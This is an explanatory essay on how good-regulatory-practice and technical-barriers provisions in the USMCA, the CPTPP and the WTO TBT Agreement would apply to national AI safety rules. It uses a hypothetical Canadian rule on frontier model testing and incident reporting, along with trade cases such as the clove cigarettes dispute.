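# How Regulatory-Cooperation Provisions in Trade Agreements Constrain National AI Safety Rules

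## Why trade agreements contain rules about rule-making

A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments promise to open their markets to one another. For most of the twentieth century, the central promise concerned tariffs, which are taxes on imports. In many agreements of the past ten years, governments also promise to publish drafts of their regulations, take comments from foreigners as well as citizens, weigh costs against benefits, and discuss their plans with trading partners. Treaty drafters call these duties "good regulatory practices" and use "regulatory cooperation" for joint work between governments to reduce the differences between their rules. Negotiators settled most of this text before any government had tried to regulate advanced AI, but it applies to regulations on almost any subject, so it can cover AI rules too.

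Four kinds of AI safety rule are at issue. The first makes developers test a model before they release it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The second requires reports of serious incidents, which those companies must send to the European Commission's AI Office under the same Act. The third has outsiders audit the developer's work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, commits its signatories to independent outside evaluation in most cases. The fourth makes developers publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, as California's SB 53 has done since January 2026.

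Suppose Canada adopted a regulation requiring developers of the most capable AI models to test them before release and report serious incidents. This example rule would apply mostly to American companies, and Canada has made promises to the United States about how it regulates.

### From tariffs to regulations

By the 2010s successive deals had removed most tariffs between the countries that negotiated these chapters, and exporters turned to the other costs of selling abroad. IATP, the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a US group critical of the new provisions, describes the shift in food and farming. With tariffs on most farm products minimal or gone, agribusiness went after "non-tariff barriers", a category that included domestic food-safety and pesticide rules. (The steep rise in US tariffs came in 2025, years after governments had signed the main treaties.)

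As the trade-law scholar Polanco points out in *Regulatory Convergence in Preferential Trade Agreements*, a company that sells in two countries with different rules may have to develop, manufacture and test its product twice, and for a smaller firm that expense can decide whether it exports at all. A regulation can also favour local firms without mentioning nationality. An inspection or labelling rule that costs foreign suppliers more than domestic ones works much like a tariff but is harder to spot.

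Most differences between national rules have innocent causes, though. Countries inherit different legal traditions, their publics want different levels of protection, and their regulators hold different information. Governments can narrow the gap by adopting the same rule or by accepting each other's rules as equivalent, which Polanco calls substantive convergence. In procedural convergence, each government keeps its own rules and agrees only on the steps for making them. Large economies have struggled with substantive convergence. The EU and the United States set up a Transatlantic Economic Council in 2007 to cut duplicate regulation, but it ran into trouble over poultry, cosmetics and electrical equipment, and ministers stopped meeting in 2010. Procedural promises are easier to sign because no government has to give up a rule it wants, and they dominate the agreements Polanco compared.

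Stuart Trew of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (CCPA), a left-leaning think tank, also attributes these provisions to business lobbying. Governments could already challenge each other's rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the results disappointed exporters. The EU, for example, largely ignored rulings against its policies on genetically modified crops and meat. According to Trew, business lobbies on both sides of the Atlantic then pressed for a say while officials were still drafting rules, so that they could prevent unwelcome ones instead of challenging them later.

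### From Washington to the treaties

The procedures are largely American in origin. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required US federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider written comments before making them final, a process called notice and comment. In 1980 Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit close to the president, which has reviewed agencies' major rules and the cost-benefit analysis behind them since 1981.

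The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, spread the model to other countries. It favoured the impact assessment, an official comparison of a proposed rule's benefits and costs with those of its alternatives, including not regulating. According to Polanco, a couple of countries used impact assessments in 1980, and more than half of the OECD's members did by 1996. The OECD issued its first recommendation on the quality of regulation in 1995 and a much fuller one, the *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance*, in 2012. Its twelve principles include public consultation on drafts, impact assessment early in the policy process, a central body to oversee regulators, periodic review of old rules and attention to international standards. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada later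 included all five.

The OECD's recommendation was not binding, and neither was a similar checklist that the OECD and the Pacific Rim forum APEC had drawn up in 2005. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a planned agreement among twelve countries, went further. The New Zealand law professor Kelsey (2023) recounts in *Preliminary analysis of the IPEF chapter on good regulatory practice* that a draft leaked in 2011 contained detailed, enforceable duties on how governments should organise their rule-making. Several developing countries refused them. The chapter that governments signed in 2016 dropped or diluted the strictest parts and ruled out enforcement.

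The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017. The other eleven countries kept most of the text, including this chapter, in the agreement now called the CPTPP. They signed it in March 2018, and it took effect that December. Meanwhile, the United States was renegotiating NAFTA, its 1994 agreement with Canada and Mexico. The replacement, the USMCA (CUSMA in Canada), has been in force since July 2020, though the United States declined in July 2026 to extend it. NAFTA had two general paragraphs on publishing new rules, while the USMCA's Chapter 28, "Good Regulatory Practices", has more than thirteen pages by IATP's count. Kelsey considers the chapter the strongest version in any trade agreement up to 2023, stricter even than the US proposals for the TPP.

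Europe took a similar approach. Canada and the EU finished negotiating a trade agreement in 2014 with a chapter titled "Regulatory Cooperation", the first of its kind, and the EU and Britain have since built on it. Polanco lists twenty agreements that had one type of chapter or the other by the end of 2023.

### Four layers of obligation

The oldest and widest layer is the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which binds every WTO member. It governs technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or how it is made, as well as voluntary standards and the testing of products against either. The US Trade Representative's explainer *Technical Barriers to Trade* describes the agreement's aim as preventing the use of technical requirements as unnecessary barriers to trade. The agreement too provides for notice and comment, and the US International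 Trade Administration advises American companies that they can obtain other countries' draft rules and respond to them. It covers all goods but not services, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in the WTO*. That limit matters a good deal for AI models, which companies mostly sell as online services.

Trade agreements such as the USMCA and the CPTPP have chapters on technical barriers to trade. These repeat much of the WTO text and add duties that bind a smaller group of countries, sometimes for a single industry. The USMCA has annexes on chemicals, cosmetics, pharmaceuticals and the energy performance of appliances, among other products, but none on AI.

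Chapters on good regulatory practices are separate and differ in scope. Chapter 28 of the USMCA covers binding regulations from central-government agencies, subject to a list of exceptions, whether they concern car parts or chatbots. IATP objects to this breadth because the duties apply even to regulations with no connection to trade.

Digital economy agreements, the newest layer, deal only with digital trade. The best known is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. These agreements often have a clause on AI governance in which governments agree to promote common principles. Some also contain a source-code rule, as do the digital chapters of the USMCA and the CPTPP. This rule bars governments from demanding access to a foreign firm's source code as a condition of selling its software.

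Canada belongs to the WTO, the USMCA and the CPTPP, so officials drafting the example rule would have to check it against several treaties that differ in wording and enforcement.

### Who can complain, and about what

Only a government can bring a case under these provisions. If Canada adopted the example rule, the United States or Mexico could challenge it under the USMCA, while an American AI company could only lobby Washington to do so. (Investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign company itself sues a government, sits in a separate chapter of the USMCA and is open only between the United States and Mexico.)

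HillNotes' *The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement* (2022), from the Canadian parliamentary library, describes how disputes between governments are settled. The two governments first hold consultations, normally within 30 days. If those fail, either side can ask for a panel of arbitrators, usually five, whom the governments choose from an agreed roster. The panel has 150 days from the appointment of its last member to deliver an initial report, and generally another 30 to deliver the final one. If it finds a breach and the governments cannot settle within 45 days, the complaining side may withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value, for example by raising import duties, as Global Affairs Canada's *State-to-state dispute settlement chapter summary* explains. A panel cannot strike down a law, so the pressure to comply comes from the possible loss of trade benefits. Cases are rare. Brookings'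 *The USMCA dispute settlement mechanism has been successful*, by a former US trade official, counts four completed disputes between governments in the agreement's first five years, compared with three in NAFTA's quarter-century.

In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty, while "should" makes a recommendation that a government can disregard without breaking a promise. The difference matters a great deal to negotiators. In the final hours of the 2015 Paris climate talks, US officials noticed that the draft used "shall" in saying that developed countries would take the lead with economy-wide emissions targets. That duty would have forced the deal before a Republican-led Senate. E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* reported that Secretary of State John Kerry insisted the United States could not support the agreement unless the wording changed. The final text uses "should".

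Much treaty language falls somewhere in between. The scholar Sebastian Oberthür, in Carbon Brief's *The legal form of the Paris climate agreement*, described the ideal obligation as a "shall" joined to a precise action and a deadline; a phrase like "as appropriate" weakens it. The USMCA's Chapter 28, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, mixes firm and weak wording. Each government "shall" let any interested person, wherever they live, comment on a draft regulation on terms no worse than its own people enjoy. It "should" encourage impact assessments "in appropriate circumstances". When it carries out an assessment, it "shall maintain procedures that promote the consideration of" alternatives, so the procedures are mandatory but what they must achieve is loosely defined.

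Even a binding duty may not be enforceable before a dispute panel. The CPTPP's equivalent chapter, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, consists mostly of "should" clauses, and its last article excludes the whole chapter from dispute settlement. USMCA governments can bring Chapter 28 disputes to a panel, but only over a "sustained or recurring" failure to comply.

### The case for and against

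Supporters see these chapters as a way to improve domestic rule-making that also helps trade. The OECD argues that consultation brings in the knowledge of the people a rule will affect, and that an early impact assessment makes officials ask whether a rule is necessary and which version would work best. Global Affairs Canada's *Good regulatory practices chapter summary* adds that countries that follow the same practices can have confidence in one another's systems, and that their regulators can then choose to align their rules. *U.S. Seeks Improved Trade Regulation in Latin America*, from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the US Trade Representative made a similar case in a declaration with thirteen other governments in the Americas. Supporters can also point to Chapter 28 itself, which leaves each government free to pursue health and safety goals at the level it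 considers appropriate. Polanco judges that the commitments to consider other countries' rules are soft enough to leave "plenty of room for divergence".

Critics answer that a government can remain free to choose its goals and still lose years in reaching them. IATP calls this "paralysis by analysis". One of its examples is a US rule requiring polluters to report water discharges online. The Environmental Protection Agency began work in 2002, proposed the rule in 2013 and adopted it in 2015, after the White House review office had held it for almost a year and a half and farm lobbyists had won concessions. That delay arose under American law, years before the USMCA, so it illustrates what such reviews can do but doesn't show how much a treaty adds.

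Critics worry about corporate influence as much as delay. In principle anyone may comment on a draft rule, but multinational companies have the staff to comment in every country at once. On one technical committee for chemicals under an earlier US–Canada cooperation scheme, IATP found that three of the 24 regular members represented health or environmental concerns. Critics also suspect that the standard of proof is tilted against precautionary rules. A contributor to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Regulatory Issues in the New NAFTA* (2018) observed that Chapter 28 stresses science-based risk assessment and never uses the word "precautionary". AI safety rules are often precautionary because they address harms that nobody has yet measured.

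The promised gain in quality has also been uneven. Kelsey cites a 2015 review of 50 impact statements in New Zealand, which has long used them, in which only 15 fully met the government's own criteria. In a study of United States assessments from 2008 to 2013, the average score was barely 50 percent. In its own 2019 stocktaking, the OECD found that the vast majority of adherents could use its recommendation far more actively.

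The two camps agree more about the practices than their language suggests. Kelsey accepts that some elements may well help governments make informed, consistent decisions, but she objects to fixing them in a treaty when any country could adopt them by itself and later change its mind. Supporters want them in a treaty because exporters cannot plan around a procedure that the next government may drop. Trew, a critic of the USMCA chapter, concedes that its requirements for internal review essentially lock in what was already Canadian federal policy in 2018. On that reading, the agreement added few new steps to Canadian rule-making but made the existing ones harder to remove if a later government decided that AI called for a quicker procedure.

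## Which AI rules the provisions cover

Whether a treaty covers the example rule depends on details that have little to do with AI, such as who signs the rule and what happens to a company that ignores it. In the example, the Canadian Parliament passes a short act on advanced AI and leaves the specifics to regulations. Officials in the industry department draft a regulation that requires developers to test their models, report incidents and send the department their test results. Developers that break the rule pay fines. The cabinet approves the final text.

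### The definitions in Chapter 28

The duties in Chapter 28 of the USMCA apply to regulations, which Article 28.1 defines as mandatory measures of general application that a regulatory authority has "adopted, issued, or maintained". A regulatory authority is an administrative body of the central government that "develops, proposes or adopts" regulations, so legislatures and courts do not count.

A regulation must be of "general application", which excludes decisions about a single company, such as an order to one developer to withdraw one model. It must also be "mandatory", which excludes voluntary schemes such as Canada's 2023 code of conduct for generative AI. Annex 28-A, a list of exclusions at the end of the chapter, explicitly excludes general policy statements and guidance that create no enforceable requirements.

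Chapter 28 does not apply to acts of Parliament because legislatures do not count as regulatory authorities. Parliament could therefore write the testing duty into the act itself without any obligations under the chapter. But a definition of "most capable model" can go out of date within months, and amending an act takes far longer than amending a regulation, so lawmakers tend to leave such details to the executive. A Canadian AI bill that lapsed in January 2025, for example, would have let the cabinet set the criteria for the "high-impact" systems it covered.

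A bill is still subject to Article 29.2, in a separate chapter on publication, which applies to any measure that a government plans to adopt on a matter the agreement covers. As the Canadian government explained in the Canada Gazette (2020), the country's official journal, each country must publish such measures in advance "to the extent possible" and give interested persons and the other governments a reasonable chance to comment. Parliament already publishes its bills before voting on them, so this duty would rarely add much.

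### What Annex 28-A leaves out

The annex has a separate list for each country. In the text that Global Affairs Canada publishes, Canada's list excludes measures concerning "a military, foreign affairs, or national security function" of its government. The American list mentions military and foreign affairs functions but not national security, and Mexico's mentions the navy and defence.

Canada could try to use the wider wording for AI. Tests of advanced models look for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are the business of security agencies. If the example rule sent test results to those agencies to support their work, the government could plausibly say that it concerned a national security function. A general duty on companies to test their models fits less easily, because the exclusion refers to functions of the government and not to every rule with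 a security motive. (Security exceptions, which a government pleads as a defence before a panel, are a different device. A measure on the Annex 28-A list never comes under the chapter in the first place.)

Another exclusion on both the Canadian and American lists has received less attention and may be more useful. It exempts measures concerning public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. A government could therefore require safety tests from every company that sells it AI services or uses publicly funded computing power, without Chapter 28 applying. Developers that seek neither public funding nor government customers would not be subject to the requirement. The chapter also excludes financial services, so it would not cover a banking regulator's rules on AI in lending.

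For Canada alone, the annex excludes any measure that is not a regulation under the Government of Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act* (2015). That act covers instruments made under legislative power delegated by Parliament, as well as those whose breach carries a fine or imprisonment. The example rule meets both descriptions. But since Canada writes this definition, Parliament could arguably take a future AI instrument out of the treaty chapter by exempting it from the act. Federal policy discourages this. In its *Requirements for developing, managing and reviewing regulations* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees federal rule-making, allows exemptions only in exceptional circumstances and with cabinet approval, and does not accept a wish to avoid the government's rule-making procedures as a justification.

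The annex also states that the US President is not a regulatory authority, so a president can issue an executive order on AI without publishing a draft. But the chapter applies once an agency writes binding rules to carry out the order.

### When the cabinet makes the rule

Canada has an exclusion of the same kind, and it raises the hardest question about the example rule. Under the annex, the Governor in Council is not a regulatory authority. The Governor in Council is the Governor General acting on the advice of ministers, in practice the cabinet committee called the Treasury Board. A Government of Canada guide (2025) lists Governor in Council regulations as one of three main categories of federal regulation. Another is regulations that a single minister makes under a power from Parliament.

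Read literally, the exclusion covers the example rule. A measure is a "regulation" only if a regulatory authority has adopted, issued or maintained it, and here the Governor in Council adopts and issues the rule. On this reading, the chapter does not apply even if officials wrote every word. The cabinet sometimes proposes the draft as well, which can strengthen this reading. When Canada published its plan to ban six categories of single-use plastics in December 2021, the Governor in Council formally proposed it on the environment minister's recommendation, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Notice of objection* (2022), written on behalf of an industry coalition.

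The opposite reading relies on the other definition, under which a body is a regulatory authority if it "develops" or "proposes" a regulation. A department develops regulations even when the cabinet does the rest. The main duty to publish drafts, in Article 28.9, applies "when a regulatory authority is developing a regulation", which describes the department's stage of the work. A department that administers and enforces a rule for years arguably also "maintains" it. The literal reading would also exclude a whole category of Canadian regulations from a chapter meant to cover government-wide practice, because of one line in an annex.

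In Canada, this second reading would not cover acts of Parliament, even though departments develop bills, because under the Statutory Instruments Act a cabinet regulation is a regulation and a bill is not. Without that distinction, a reading that required only that a department develop the text would cover acts despite the exclusion of legislatures.

Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. Under a footnote reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Good Regulatory Practices* (2023), a Canadian authority "finalizes its work" when the final regulation appears in Part II of the Canada Gazette. Both cabinet and ministers' regulations appear there, so the footnote is consistent with both readings. When Canada opened online commenting for all proposed regulations in Part I of the Gazette in 2022, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Canada Gazette launches new online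 commenting feature for regulations* (2022) described the feature as fulfilling an obligation under the agreement, without distinguishing cabinet drafts from others. But governments often do more than a treaty requires, and a country's own practice binds it only if that practice reflects what all the parties understood.

Canada's later trade agreement with Ukraine defines a regulatory authority more simply, as "a regulation making authority at the central level of government" (Global Affairs Canada, *Good Regulatory Practices*, 2023). That definition depends on who makes a rule, whereas the USMCA's also depends on who drafts it. The difference suggests that the USMCA's negotiators wanted Chapter 28 to cover officials' drafting but not ministers' own deliberations. That seems the better reading, and under it the chapter covers the example rule. But a Canadian lawyer could reasonably argue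 the opposite, and none of the disputes completed in the USMCA's first five years concerned this chapter.

The department's daily work would be much the same whether or not the chapter covers regulations made by the cabinet. Canada's domestic procedures already call for publication of a draft and an impact analysis for both cabinet and ministerial regulations. But the United States could complain to a panel about Canada repeatedly skipping those steps only if the chapter applies. Parliament could remove the doubt by giving the power to a minister instead of the cabinet, in which case the chapter would clearly apply.

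### The CPTPP lets each country draw the line

Chapter 25 of the CPTPP similarly defines a regulatory measure as a mandatory measure of general application that regulatory agencies adopt, but it lets each government choose which of its measures the chapter covers. Article 25.3, in Global Affairs Canada's text, gives a new member one year to publish that choice and says the member "should aim to achieve significant coverage". In the Canada Gazette (2020), the Canadian government called this scope "self-defining and flexible". A country could set it by level or branch of government, by sector, or by any other factor. A member could therefore leave AI out altogether without breaking a binding obligation.

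The United Kingdom chose a broad definition, published on 1 August 2025 as *CPTPP Article 25.3* (2025). It includes acts of the UK Parliament and the statutory instruments that ministers make under them. A measure must relate to both business activity and a matter the agreement covers. The definition excludes taxes, procurement, grants and orders that only set an act's starting date. Australia also included acts of its national parliament, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Chapter Summary*. Both choices are odd because the treaty's own definition refers to measures adopted by agencies, which do not pass acts of Parliament.

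An act on advanced AI would therefore fall under the CPTPP chapter in Britain, but the same act in Canada would fall outside the USMCA chapter. The British definition describes a regulatory agency as a ministerial department, so it seems to exclude rules from an independent regulator such as Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online-safety law, unless a minister puts them into a statutory instrument. It also excludes Acts of the Scottish Parliament.

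These details matter directly to Canadian companies because the CPTPP took effect between Canada and the UK on 1 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership into force*. Falling within the definition has little effect, however, because the chapter's duties are weak and unenforceable, which is also why Britain could accept a broad scope.

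Governments can bring disputes under Article 26.2 of the CPTPP, which, like its USMCA counterpart, calls for advance publication and a chance to comment "to the extent possible" on matters the agreement covers. The article applies regardless of how a country has defined its scope under Chapter 25, but the phrase "to the extent possible" would make a case hard to win.

### States and provinces

Chapter 28 applies only to the central government and does not cover laws passed by legislatures. Each limit excludes the main American laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), which come from California, New York and Illinois. Rules that state agencies write under these laws are also excluded, as is anything Ontario or Quebec might adopt.

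If Canada issues a federal regulation on advanced AI models, it takes on Chapter 28 duties towards the United States, but the United States has no equivalent duties towards Canada as long as it leaves the subject to the states. A Canadian developer has no right under the chapter to comment on a California rule, however much the rule affects its business.

Other parts of the USMCA also bind lower levels of government. The investment chapter covers central, regional and local governments, and anyone to whom they delegate authority. It mainly forbids treating foreign investors worse because of their nationality. A Canadian province, for example, must treat American investors at least as well as it treats the most favoured Canadian investors in like circumstances. A state AI law that places the same duties on every large developer would comply with this rule, while one that exempted local firms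 might not.

The treaties' provisions on product rules apply only partly to governments below the national level. According to the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018), the CPTPP's chapter on technical barriers deals mainly with central government, but it asks each country to take "reasonable measures" to encourage the level directly below to follow the chapter too. The TBT Agreement also requires reasonable measures with respect to local governments. How much that would matter for AI depends on whether these treaty rules apply to AI at all.

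### Is an AI model a product?

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", but not to services. An AI model can be supplied to customers as a product or a service.

A medical scanner may contain software that marks suspected tumours. The scanner is a good because it is a physical product that passes through customs. A rule on how accurate the software must be is a rule about the scanner, so the TBT Agreement applies.

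It is disputed whether a downloadable AI model is a good or a service. Some developers publish a model's weights, the file of its learned parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. On a disc, that file would be a good, but WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether sending such files electronically turns them into something else. Drafters of later agreements have worked around the problem. The CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter defines "digital product" broadly enough to include software, and a footnote leaves open whether trade in such products is trade in goods or services.

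Companies sell most of the strongest models in a third way, as access over the internet. The company runs the model on its own servers and sends back answers to the customer's requests, so the customer never receives the model. This looks like a service, and the WTO's separate agreement on services lacks the TBT Agreement's detailed rules on regulation.

One regulation may therefore be subject to the TBT Agreement for one company and not for its competitor, or for only some of a single company's sales. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Milena da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the agreement among the unresolved challenges. Governments have still notified AI measures to the WTO's TBT committee. The EU notified its draft AI Act, for example, and China has since complained about it there. Governments can notify a measure as a precaution because doing so does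 not commit them to the view that the agreement applies.

Even when a product contains AI, a rule counts as a technical regulation only if it lays down the product's characteristics or how it is made. The WTO's Appellate Body read this requirement fairly strictly in 2014, in the dispute over the EU's ban on seal products. The ban had exceptions that depended on who had hunted the seal and why. The Appellate Body held that the measure as a whole did not lay down product characteristics, although it determined which products companies could sell. It did not rule on whether the measure was a rule about production methods.

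The example rule is similarly hard to classify as a technical regulation, because it requires developers to run tests and report incidents but sets no result that a model must achieve. A model could do badly in every test and still be legal to release. These duties concern the company's conduct more than the model's characteristics, although a complaining government could argue that testing before release is part of how a model is made. If Canada added a pass mark, for instance by forbidding the release of any model that gives meaningful help with a biological weapon, the rule would be a technical regulation for AI inside goods, but still not for models that customers reach online.

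These limits matter because companies that object to a foreign regulation usually invoke product rules first. In September 2020 dozens of trade associations wrote to Canada's trade minister about the plastics plan, citing the USMCA's annex on chemicals and the TBT Agreement's ban on technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary, but not Chapter 28 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce 2020). Some American businesses raised Chapter 28 elsewhere, according to a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee quoted on openparliament.ca. The witness thought this "a pretty excessive use of the chapter" and wondered whether Canada might need a waiver from it. An AI company would have no annex for its industry and only a doubtful claim under the TBT rules, so it would have more reason than the plastics makers to turn to Chapter 28.

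### Classifying current AI rules

The table applies these tests to the example rule and to existing AI measures. Its last row concerns Japan, a CPTPP member whose parliament passed an AI promotion act in 2025. The act is in force and directs companies to cooperate with government AI policy, but it sets no penalties, so it is doubtful that compliance is "mandatory" in the treaty's sense.

| Measure | Legal form | USMCA Chapter 28 | CPTPP Chapter 25 | TBT Agreement |
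|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example rule | Canadian federal regulation, drafted by a department and made by the cabinet | Probably covered; Canada could argue that the cabinet exclusion applies | Depends on the scope Canada has chosen | Mostly not: it sets no pass mark, and most such models are online services |
| EU AI Act | EU legislation | No; the EU is not a party | No; the EU is not a party | Yes for AI inside products such as medical devices; doubtful for models offered online |
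| California, New York and Illinois frontier-AI laws | State legislation | No; state level, and passed by legislatures | No; the United States is not a party | Doubtful; the duties fall mainly on developers' conduct, and most of the models are online services |
| Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House | Promises by companies | No; not mandatory, and the President is not a regulatory authority | No; the United States is not a party | Not a technical regulation, because compliance is voluntary |
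| Japan's 2025 AI act | National legislation without penalties | No; Japan is not a party | Depends on the scope Japan has chosen; doubtful because it has no penalties | No; it sets no product requirements |

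## Publishing drafts and taking comments from abroad

If Chapter 28 covers the example rule, Canada's duties begin before its officials have written a draft. Article 28.6 of the USMCA requires each government to publish a yearly list of the regulations it reasonably expects to propose or adopt in the next 12 months. The article recommends, but does not require, that each entry name an official who knows the subject and indicate, if known, which sectors the rule will affect and whether it is likely to have a significant effect on trade.

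American AI companies could therefore learn that Canada was planning a testing requirement, and whom to contact about it, months before a text existed. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog compared the list to an "early warning system". It noted that WTO members already notify one another of draft product rules, but seldom say much about the sectors affected and do not analyse the likely effect on trade. Exporting countries usually raise those points later, in WTO committees.

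The duty to publish a yearly list of planned regulations changed little in Canada. A federal directive (Government of Canada, 2012) already required departments to publish yearly plans of coming regulations, with a contact for each. The current directive, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, sets a 24-month horizon, twice the treaty's, and invites comments on the plans. The treaty's list covers only what officials reasonably expect, so a rule prompted by an unforeseen danger does not have to wait for the next list.

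### From draft to final rule

Under "normal circumstances," Article 28.9 requires the government to publish the draft text and any impact assessment, explain the rule's aims and the main alternatives it is considering, and name an official who can answer questions. The government must also release the data and scientific analyses it relied on, including any risk assessment. It must do all this while officials can still change the text.

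The duty to release evidence could be awkward for AI rules, because the best evidence for a testing rule may be results showing how a particular model helps someone make a pathogen, or a confidential report from a developer. Article 28.9 of the USMCA lets governments withhold confidential information when they publish the comments they receive, but it has no such exemption for the evidence behind a draft. Canada could invoke the agreement's general exception for essential security, or it could build its public case on material that is safe to release.

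Once the draft is out, "any interested person, regardless of domicile" may send written comments, according to the text published by the International Trade Administration. A laboratory in Beijing or a professor in Nairobi could therefore comment on the example rule, but only the United States or Mexico could object if Canada ignored their comments.

If the government expects a draft to affect trade significantly, it "should normally" allow at least 60 days for comments, and longer for complex rules. For other drafts, it must try to allow four weeks. It must also consider reasonable requests for more time, though it may refuse them. The comment period is the part of the process that companies would most like to lengthen, but the 60-day minimum is only a recommendation, so a 30-day period for the example rule would not break a binding duty.

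The firmer duties come at the end of the process. Officials "shall evaluate" the information in the comments. Along with the final rule, the government must publish its views on the substantive issues raised in timely comments, its reasons for any significant changes to the draft, the major alternatives it considered, and how the rule relates to the key evidence.

Article 28.12, which contains these last requirements, obliges officials to answer comments in writing but does not oblige a government to accept any of them. A large developer could submit technical comments raising dozens of points about test methods, reporting deadlines and trade secrets. Officials would need a position on each substantive point, although they could answer similar ones together. The developer's home government could later quote those answers in a complaint. Thorough replies take time, and no treaty specifies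 how much.

### Who comments, and with what effect

Organised businesses use the right to comment most effectively, at least in the United States, where the procedure is oldest. In a 2006 study, the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but showed no such tendency towards other groups. The study sorted commenters by type of interest, so it does not show whether foreign companies fared better or worse than American ones.

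Early consultation on AI rules drew a more mixed group of respondents. The European Commission received 1,215 contributions on its 2020 white paper on AI, the forerunner of the AI Act. Companies and business associations sent 352 of them, individuals 406 and civil-society groups 160. These counts are a poor measure of influence, though, because the companies that build the most capable models know what testing costs and what their own tests have found, and a regulator without its own laboratory has few other sources for that information.

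Foreign objections did not stop Canada's plastics ban. The American trade associations protested with a detailed treaty argument, but Canada published the final regulations in June 2022, and the ban on making and importing most of the items took effect that December. This is only one case, and the protests may have shaped some details of the rule.

Unlike the plastics ban, the example rule would apply mostly to American companies, so most foreign commenters would be the companies being regulated, with fewer Canadian firms of the same kind to support or contradict them. These companies hardly need the treaty to be heard, since several of the largest have Canadian offices that could comment as residents. The benefit to them of Chapter 28 is that a future government could not stop accepting comments from abroad without risking a complaint.

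### The WTO and CPTPP versions

Older duties on product rules cover fewer regulations but constrain governments more. Under Article 2.9 of the TBT Agreement, a government planning a technical regulation must notify other WTO members if the rule may significantly affect trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from it. The text reproduced in the OAS's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* requires notice early enough for amendments and reasonable time for other members to comment. The right to comment belongs to governments, so a company that wants to use it has to persuade its own trade ministry to write.

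Article 8.7 of the CPTPP extends the right to comment on draft rules to companies and individuals from member countries. In the World Trade Institute's text, governments "shall normally allow" 60 days for comments, and the treaty encourages them to allow 90 if they can. They must also give notice of drafts that follow an international standard, which the WTO rules don't require. If a final rule has a significant effect on trade, the government must publish its responses to the substantive comments no later than the rule itself. If another member asks which alternatives the government considered, the government has 60 days to answer. The CPTPP is looser than Chapter 28 in letting governments publish a discussion paper or a summary instead of a full draft.

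The largest difference is how long a government must wait before a finished rule takes effect. Chapter 28 requires the government to announce the date by which companies must comply but sets no minimum wait. Article 2.12 of the TBT Agreement requires a "reasonable interval" between a technical regulation's publication and its entry into force, so that foreign producers can adapt. Article 8.8 of the CPTPP defines that interval as normally at least six months, the same definition WTO ministers adopted in 2001.

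| | USMCA Chapter 28 | CPTPP Chapter 8 | TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | Central-government regulations on almost any subject | Technical regulations and testing procedures for goods | Technical regulations and testing procedures for goods |
| Who may comment | Any interested person, anywhere | Governments, companies and individuals from member countries | Governments of WTO members |
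| Time for comments | 60 days recommended if the effect on trade is significant; otherwise governments try to allow four weeks | Normally 60 days | "Reasonable time", which Canada treats as 60 days |
| Reply to comments | Published views on substantive issues | Published responses to substantive issues | Discussion on request |
| Wait before the rule binds | No minimum | Normally six months or more | Normally six months or more |

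As written, the example rule probably falls only under Chapter 28. If Canada added a pass mark for AI inside goods, the duties in the other two columns would apply to that part of the rule.

### The clove cigarettes dispute

WTO judges examined the notice requirement and the six-month interval together in a dispute over flavoured cigarettes. On 22 June 2009 the United States enacted a tobacco-control act that banned cigarettes with a characterising flavour, such as clove, but exempted tobacco and menthol. The ban was meant to reduce smoking among the young and took effect three months later.

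The exemption mattered because clove and menthol cigarettes came mostly from different countries. According to the American Society of International Law's *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*, clove cigarettes made up 0.1 percent of the American market, and the vast majority came from Indonesia. A quarter of American smokers used menthol cigarettes, most of them made in the United States. Indonesia requested consultations on 7 April 2010, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes*, and a WTO panel took up the case that July.

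Indonesia won on three points in the WTO Appellate Body's report, *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2012).

The panel found that the United States had failed to notify other WTO members of the planned ban, its purpose and the products it covered while Congress could still have amended it. The United States did not appeal this finding. Because the ban was a statute, the finding means that the TBT Agreement can require notice of a bill before a legislature, even though Chapter 28 of the USMCA would not cover it. A related claim failed because Indonesia had never asked for a copy of the draft.

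The three-month wait was also too short. The United States argued that the ministers' six-month definition was not a binding rule. The Appellate Body agreed that the ministers had skipped a step needed for a formal interpretation of the treaty, but held that their decision still recorded what WTO members had agreed "reasonable interval" meant. Once Indonesia had shown that the wait was under six months, the burden shifted to the United States to justify the shorter period by proving that the problem was urgent, that Indonesian producers could have adapted in three months, or that a six-month wait would have defeated the purpose of the ban.

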